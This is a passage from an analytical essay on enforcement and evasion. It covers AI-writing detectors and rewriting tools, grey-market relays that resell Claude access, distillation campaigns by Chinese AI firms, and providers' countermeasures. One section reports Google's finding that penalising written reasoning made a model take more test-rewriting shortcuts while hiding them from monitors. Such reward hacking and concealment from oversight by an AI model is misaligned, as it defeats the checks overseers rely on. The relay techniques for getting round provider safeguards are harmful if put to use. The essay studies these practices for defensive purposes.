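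Those 45 honest customers can make traces of rewriting poor evidence of cheating. If a new detector recognises 90% of rewritten essays, it will flag 45 of the dishonest customers and about 40 of the honest ones. Together with the original detector's flags on everyone else, this raises the innocent share of flagged students from 9% to 35%. Most of the innocent students flagged would have bought the tool because they feared a false accusation. If the new detector does not recognise rewritten essays, the honest customers are safe, but so are nearly all the dishonest ones.

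Detectors can also flag honest students who use AI only to edit, which makes a flag weaker evidence of cheating. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini to improve the prose of human-written abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. They conclude that honest editing now carries more risk of punishment than cheating with a rewriting tool. However, their prompt asked for more than grammar fixes, and not every university would call that honest. The detectors were correct that AI had changed the wording, so whether these were false positives depends, as with the pet-sticker shop, on what the enforcer cares about.

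Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 27% of unaltered theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. They link high scores to formal vocabulary, but AI use seems a better explanation for most of the gap, since neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013–15, when the vocabulary was presumably just as formal.

### Should a score count in discipline?

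Some universities have banned, disabled or discouraged their detectors. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) describes a wider move away from them in the United States. One reason is that accused students may be unable to prove their innocence. Fortune (2025) quotes an academic who helped draft her university's AI guidelines and found that faculty had become more hesitant to report violations for fear of accusing someone unfairly. Moorhouse and Jia, who lean towards disabling the detectors, say students now treat revision as a way to lower a detection score instead of improving an argument.

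Institutions that keep detectors mostly say a score should start a conversation. Florida's Broward County school district, which has more than 230,000 students, uses Turnitin for "conversation and feedback, not grading", an official told NPR for *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). Turnitin says its scores should not be the sole basis for punishing a student, and that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing. The University of Bristol kept Turnitin's reports but warned staff about occasional false positives. Its *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) also warned that, because of a software update, a final essay might score differently from its draft, so a student who had checked in advance could still be flagged.

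The best detectors are now accurate enough to weaken the argument that detectors constantly accuse innocent people. A university that dropped its detector because of error rates in 2023 would have reason to reconsider. It would still have to choose among detectors that differ widely, and a low false positive rate on old human writing is little help in predicting how a detector will treat students who use AI for permitted editing.

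Some Chinese universities adopted the weakest policy, under which a score above the cap meant rejection and could delay graduation. This made the cap a target and gave every worried student a reason to pay for rewriting. Nanjing University warned its staff in May 2025 not to rely solely on the results. Talking to students gives honest ones a chance to show drafts and explain their argument, while those who cannot explain it stand to lose far more than $20 a month. But each conversation takes up teachers' time, which automated detection was supposed to save.

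Other teachers have changed their assignments so that they don't depend on detectors. Fortune reports that many have given up take-home exams, and that some have returned to pen and paper or moved homework into the classroom. These changes eliminate the market for rewriting, but students also do less of the long, independent writing that detectors were meant to protect.

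## Automated oversight of AI when others are paid to predict it

AI can play three roles in the contest between an enforcer and the people it judges. It can be the enforcer, as when a detector scores an essay or Meta's software decides an appeal. It can be what the enforcer oversees, as when companies that sell access to AI models check who opens an account, filter requests and monitor what the models do. It can also be the adviser, since a chatbot will suggest how to word an appeal or lay out a web page for far less than a consultant charges.

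The same company can be both enforcer and adviser. It may use one AI model to screen the requests that customers send to another, while some of those customers are asking for help with a different company's rules.

### Assistants as advisers

The evidence that AI assistants are taking over the consultants' work is mostly indirect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau named AI tools among the causes of the surge in credit complaints it received. This suggests that people use assistants to do what credit repair firms do, but it doesn't show how often they do so or how well it works.

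The most detailed account comes from computer security. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have taken software meant for testing defences with AI agents and turned it on other people's systems. The NCSC says the agents work faster than unaided human attackers, search exhaustively, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run, but that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. This is an agency's description of incidents, not an experiment, but it suggests that AI has so far done more to lower the cost of expert help than to improve it.

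An assistant also gets less feedback than a consultant. Cynthia Stine's consultancy saw which of its Amazon appeals worked. A chatbot can draw on what people have written about a rule, but users don't normally tell it how their appeals ended. It should therefore be better at general advice than at predicting an opaque rule, unless it can test the rule itself, as the attackers' agents do.

Cheap advice could even help an enforcer. The adviser in the earlier example did damage because its clients could raise their scores further than everyone else. If a chatbot gave everyone the same help, the enforcer could compensate by raising the cut-off. But people who never think to ask would then be as badly off as those who bought no advice there, and honest people may be the slowest to ask because they don't expect trouble.

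### Who resells access to AI models

The best-documented trade around AI oversight involves rules on who may use a model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, cites national security as its reason for not selling access to them in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Users in China, Russia and Iran also cannot directly access OpenAI's models (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, *Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026).

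People in China can reach these models through a relay, also known as a transfer station, which is a server that forwards their requests through its own accounts with the AI company and returns the answers. Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026) summarises research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian found a supply chain in which brokers create accounts in bulk, other firms rent out foreign phone numbers, and specialists study how Anthropic detects abuse. Resellers then package and sell the access on shopping sites such as Taobao. Each firm does only one or two of these steps, so the others keep working when Anthropic closes an account, and a new relay can appear within hours.

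The trade is fairly open. In one Beijing office building with about 30 tenants, six sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant cited in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Customers can pay through WeChat or Alipay. According to Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), cryptocurrency also helps the market work. In October 2026, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* described rapid growth in the market.

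Relays get around several rules at once. The AI company sees the relay's location instead of the customer's, so its regional limits do not stop the customer. Its identity checks apply to whoever opened the account, who may never use it. If the company bans that account, the relay can switch its customers to another. Relay software can also let many people's programs share a flat-rate subscription meant for one person, avoiding limits on use.

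The prices are extraordinary. Qian's research puts them at about a tenth of the official rate, and Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found lower ones. The cheapest of the 49 relays that he tracks sold at a median discount of 97.8%, and the tenth cheapest at 94.1%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. (Lenhard's article gives a rate of 13 cents to the dollar, which seems to confuse yuan with dollars, since the package works out at less than two cents.)

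Sellers can hardly be paying full price themselves. Team Cymru, a security company, found that account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also steal credentials, according to Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. At these prices, access to a blocked model cannot be the only attraction. Some customers presumably just want it cheaply, including criminals. The NCSC named "illegal API resellers" among the reasons why AI-assisted attacks now cost less. (An API is the connection through which one program sends requests to another.)

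### What the customers get

Many of the customers are researchers. Zhang and colleagues started from papers at two leading AI conferences and followed the web addresses in the accompanying code. They identified 17 resale services that appeared in 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using these services as misconduct in itself, since the official route may be closed or too expensive.

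The researchers then tested three popular services, each with eight models. They fingerprinted each model by sending it carefully chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 failed the identity check and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through the official connection and about 37% through the resellers.

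A failed check does not prove fraud, because fingerprinting gives a probability and faults in a service can also change its answers. But a seller has an obvious reason to advertise an expensive model and supply a cheap one, and a customer who asks a few questions may not notice. The results cover three services, so they can't show how the other 14 behave.

Resale also affects outside research on AI safety. Zhang and colleagues found that resold models sometimes scored well below the official version on harmfulness and sometimes nearly twice as high. Researchers who have no part in the contest between AI companies and relays may therefore publish findings about the wrong model if they test refusals through a reseller.

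### What Anthropic found in its own records

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described three more ambitious customers, the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude.

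Single accounts would have given little away, as the average was under 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could match that. Anthropic found the campaigns through shared traces:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What linked the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Technical details of requests that matched senior employees' public profiles |
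| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Technical details of requests, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers would be unlikely to move together so quickly, so the shift was evidence of a single buyer.

Commercial relays gave the distillers access to Anthropic's models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Those customers made the distillers harder to detect, much as honest students do for cheats who use the same rewriting tool. Blocking the unrelated customers would correctly enforce Anthropic's regional limits if they were in China, but under a rule against copying its models, most of those blocks would probably be false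 positives.

Anthropic has reasons to publicise these findings, because the three companies compete with it and it uses the case to argue for controls on exporting chips to China. Anthropic says that it attributed each campaign with high confidence and that other companies confirmed some of the evidence.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims in a joint advisory, which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory is unreliable on some details. It dates the distillation behind two DeepSeek models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied. DeepSeek's campaign was also by far the smallest of the three by Anthropic's figures, with less than 1% of the exchanges.

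### Thousands of relays running the same software

Team Cymru scanned the internet for relays and confirmed 10,867 in eight days, a number that later rose above 80,000. Over 99% of the first 10,867 ran one of two programs by the same developer, who publishes them openly. If Team Cymru found relays by looking for those programs, that share partly reflects its method. Zhang and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern, with 11 of their 17 services using open-source software for reselling access.

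Relays are easy to recognise because they run common software, but they are harder to close. They were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Team Cymru gave the addresses to the AI companies, which can block them, but seven of the newer program's 26 commercial sponsors sell residential proxies. When a relay sends its traffic through someone's home connection, the AI company no longer sees the address that Team Cymru found.

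The volume of data cannot show what the customers were doing. Seventeen relays that connected directly to Anthropic sent it about 58 times as much data as they received. Markovic reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, though Team Cymru could not read the requests and did not claim to have confirmed distillation. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the customers were using AI to write code. Coding programs often resend a long file or conversation with every request and get back a few changed lines, while a company that wants training data mainly wants long answers.

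### A penalty that emptied a signal

Relays obscure who is using a model. An overseer also needs to know what the model is doing. One proxy for that is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If a model rewrites a test instead of fixing the program that fails it, the model will often mention the shortcut in its reasoning, where a monitor can find it.

In October 2026 Google disclosed the effects of accidentally applying a training penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write there. The figures in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) come from a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solutions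 that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts. It would then take 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention would rise from 11 to 46. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

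Google also examined a comparable run after it had hidden the model's thoughts. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant during that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The exact percentages may not carry over to larger models, but Frankel and Kartik's model predicts a change in this direction, since a proxy reveals less as more depends on it.

The model learned to evade penalties through training, without anyone selling it advice. An accountant learns about a tax agency's rule by seeing clients' audits, and then has to pass the knowledge on. Here the training process did both jobs by favouring, over many attempts, whatever behaviour drew fewer penalties. Nobody had to understand the rule or intend to evade it. An enforcer therefore has no seller to prosecute, no payments to trace and no advice to buy.

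On the other hand, Google controlled the source of the pressure. Unlike Amazon, which cannot stop its merchants from hiring consultants, a developer can stop penalising written reasoning. It must then leave some objectionable reasoning uncorrected to keep the reasoning readable. Removing the penalty also cannot guarantee honest reasoning, because a model may be able to shape what it writes for other reasons. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher than any current model on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

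### Measures that providers have tried or that researchers have tested

Keeping records of queries has the strongest support. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It looks harmless alone but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company that deleted each request after answering it could not see this pattern. Trend Micro's five years of logs on Scan4You were useful for the same reason.

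The argument against keeping records is privacy, which matters more with chatbots than it did with lists of malicious web addresses because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, their lawsuits and their employers' plans. A company could keep only account details and times of use for most customers. That might have been enough to link DeepSeek's accounts, but it would not have shown what DeepSeek was trying to get, because that was in the text of its conversations.

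The three American agencies also want AI companies to share evidence about suspicious accounts, and Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing makes sense against distillers who spread their requests across several companies. But if one company makes a mistake, an honest customer could lose access to all of them and not know which one to ask for a correction.

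Limits on repeated queries look less effective. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than one person would need. This should catch careless relays. It might also have caught Moonshot, which used "hundreds" of accounts, since even 900 accounts would have averaged almost 3,800 exchanges each. But a tighter limit mostly forces a relay with 20,000 accounts to open more. It is also likely to annoy honest customers who run AI agents all day, because their usage looks much like a relay's.

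An AI company gains little by hiding what its rules forbid. The regional limits are public, and relays get around them by changing a proxy, which requires no secret knowledge. The case for secrecy is stronger for detection methods, because a relay can change its payment cards or timing as soon as it knows they matter. But Qian's account shows that people already earn a living by studying those methods. In Geary and Gouk's simulation, pooled reports quickly weakened a secret rule, although Podimata cautions that theorists have not settled on a standard way to model people who know only part of a rule. An AI company should probably hide the traces it looks for and expect to replace them often.

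The agencies recommend a more troubling form of secrecy, in which the AI company subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers. A relay knows it has been spotted when its account is banned, but it may not notice slightly worse answers. Its customer may even blame the relay, since resold models often give odd answers anyway. Distillers have some protection because, according to the same advisory, they run elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A wrongly suspected researcher or small business has no such checks, and would pay full price for unreliable answers without ever knowing there was a decision to appeal. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that do not make the service worse for legitimate customers, which is possible only if it can distinguish them from distillers.

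There is evidence on test purchases from AI as well as from the other kinds of enforcement compared here. Zhang and colleagues' audit was in effect a test purchase, and it found signs that some sellers were not supplying the models they advertised. An AI company could learn more than the researchers did, because it can see both ends of the transaction. If it bought access from a relay and sent requests that it could recognise, it would know that the accounts delivering them belonged to the relay. If the relay spread requests at random over 20,000 accounts, a thousand test requests would expose about 975 of them, and about 14,000 would expose half. At the relays' own prices, this would cost very little.

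An AI company could also use the exposed accounts to learn which traces such accounts share, as Twitter did with the accounts it bought. Twitter's sellers were back in business within two weeks, so the company would have to keep buying. It would also be paying the people it was trying to shut down, though only small sums.

### Measures that rest on analogy

Random checks worked well in Geary and Gouk's simulations, but they are much less effective against anyone who can keep trying. The agencies say that distillers' systems switch automatically to another route when one is blocked, so random blocking seems a poor defence against a relay with thousands of accounts.

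Random checks are more promising for measuring errors. Staff can estimate how much a filter misses by examining a random sample of the requests it has passed, but not by counting the requests it has blocked. They can estimate a model's errors in the same way, by examining a sample of its work instead of its written reasoning. In Google's run, the solutions showed that shortcuts were becoming more common, while the written reasoning suggested the opposite. Random checks take staff time, and checking customers' requests this way is more intrusive, because most of the conversations in a random sample would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

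Licensing advisers and resellers would let an AI company identify who is behind a request. Of the 17 services in Zhang and colleagues' study, 15 belonged to individuals who did not disclose their identity. A licence could require a reseller to name its owner and pass on an identifier for each customer, much as Italian tax returns include the accountant's code. Legitimate firms might welcome licensing if it distinguished them from the relays.

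Some of Meta's advertising partners rented out the trust that came with their status, which is a warning for licensing AI resellers. Something similar has already happened with AI companies' programmes for customers. Anthropic reports that fraudsters setting up accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened the checks. Google's trusted access scheme for Gemini 4 Argon will need the same care. Licensing also can't help people in countries where an AI company refuses to sell at all, who can only use an unlicensed relay or go without while that refusal lasts.

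There is no direct evidence from AI companies for a separate appeals channel, but the other trades provide good reason to have one. A credit bureau that sends a dispute back to the lender's faulty records will usually get the same faulty answer, and an AI company that lets the original classifier decide appeals can expect the same. A person with access to other evidence could recognise that a suspected relay is a small firm whose employees share an office connection. By recording these decisions, the company could also learn about its false positives.

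Relay operators would use the appeals channel too, and AI makes it easy to write thousands of plausible appeals. When Twitter suspended the accounts it had traced to sellers, 93% of the few appeals came from fraudulent accounts. A company could ask for proof of identity only from the small number of people who appeal, though relays can buy that as well. It also has to decide whether customers keep access while they wait. Meta left its agencies' flagged adverts running until someone had checked them, which benefited scammers. But if an AI company cuts off access first, a small firm that depends on the model may lose its own customers before anyone reads its appeal.
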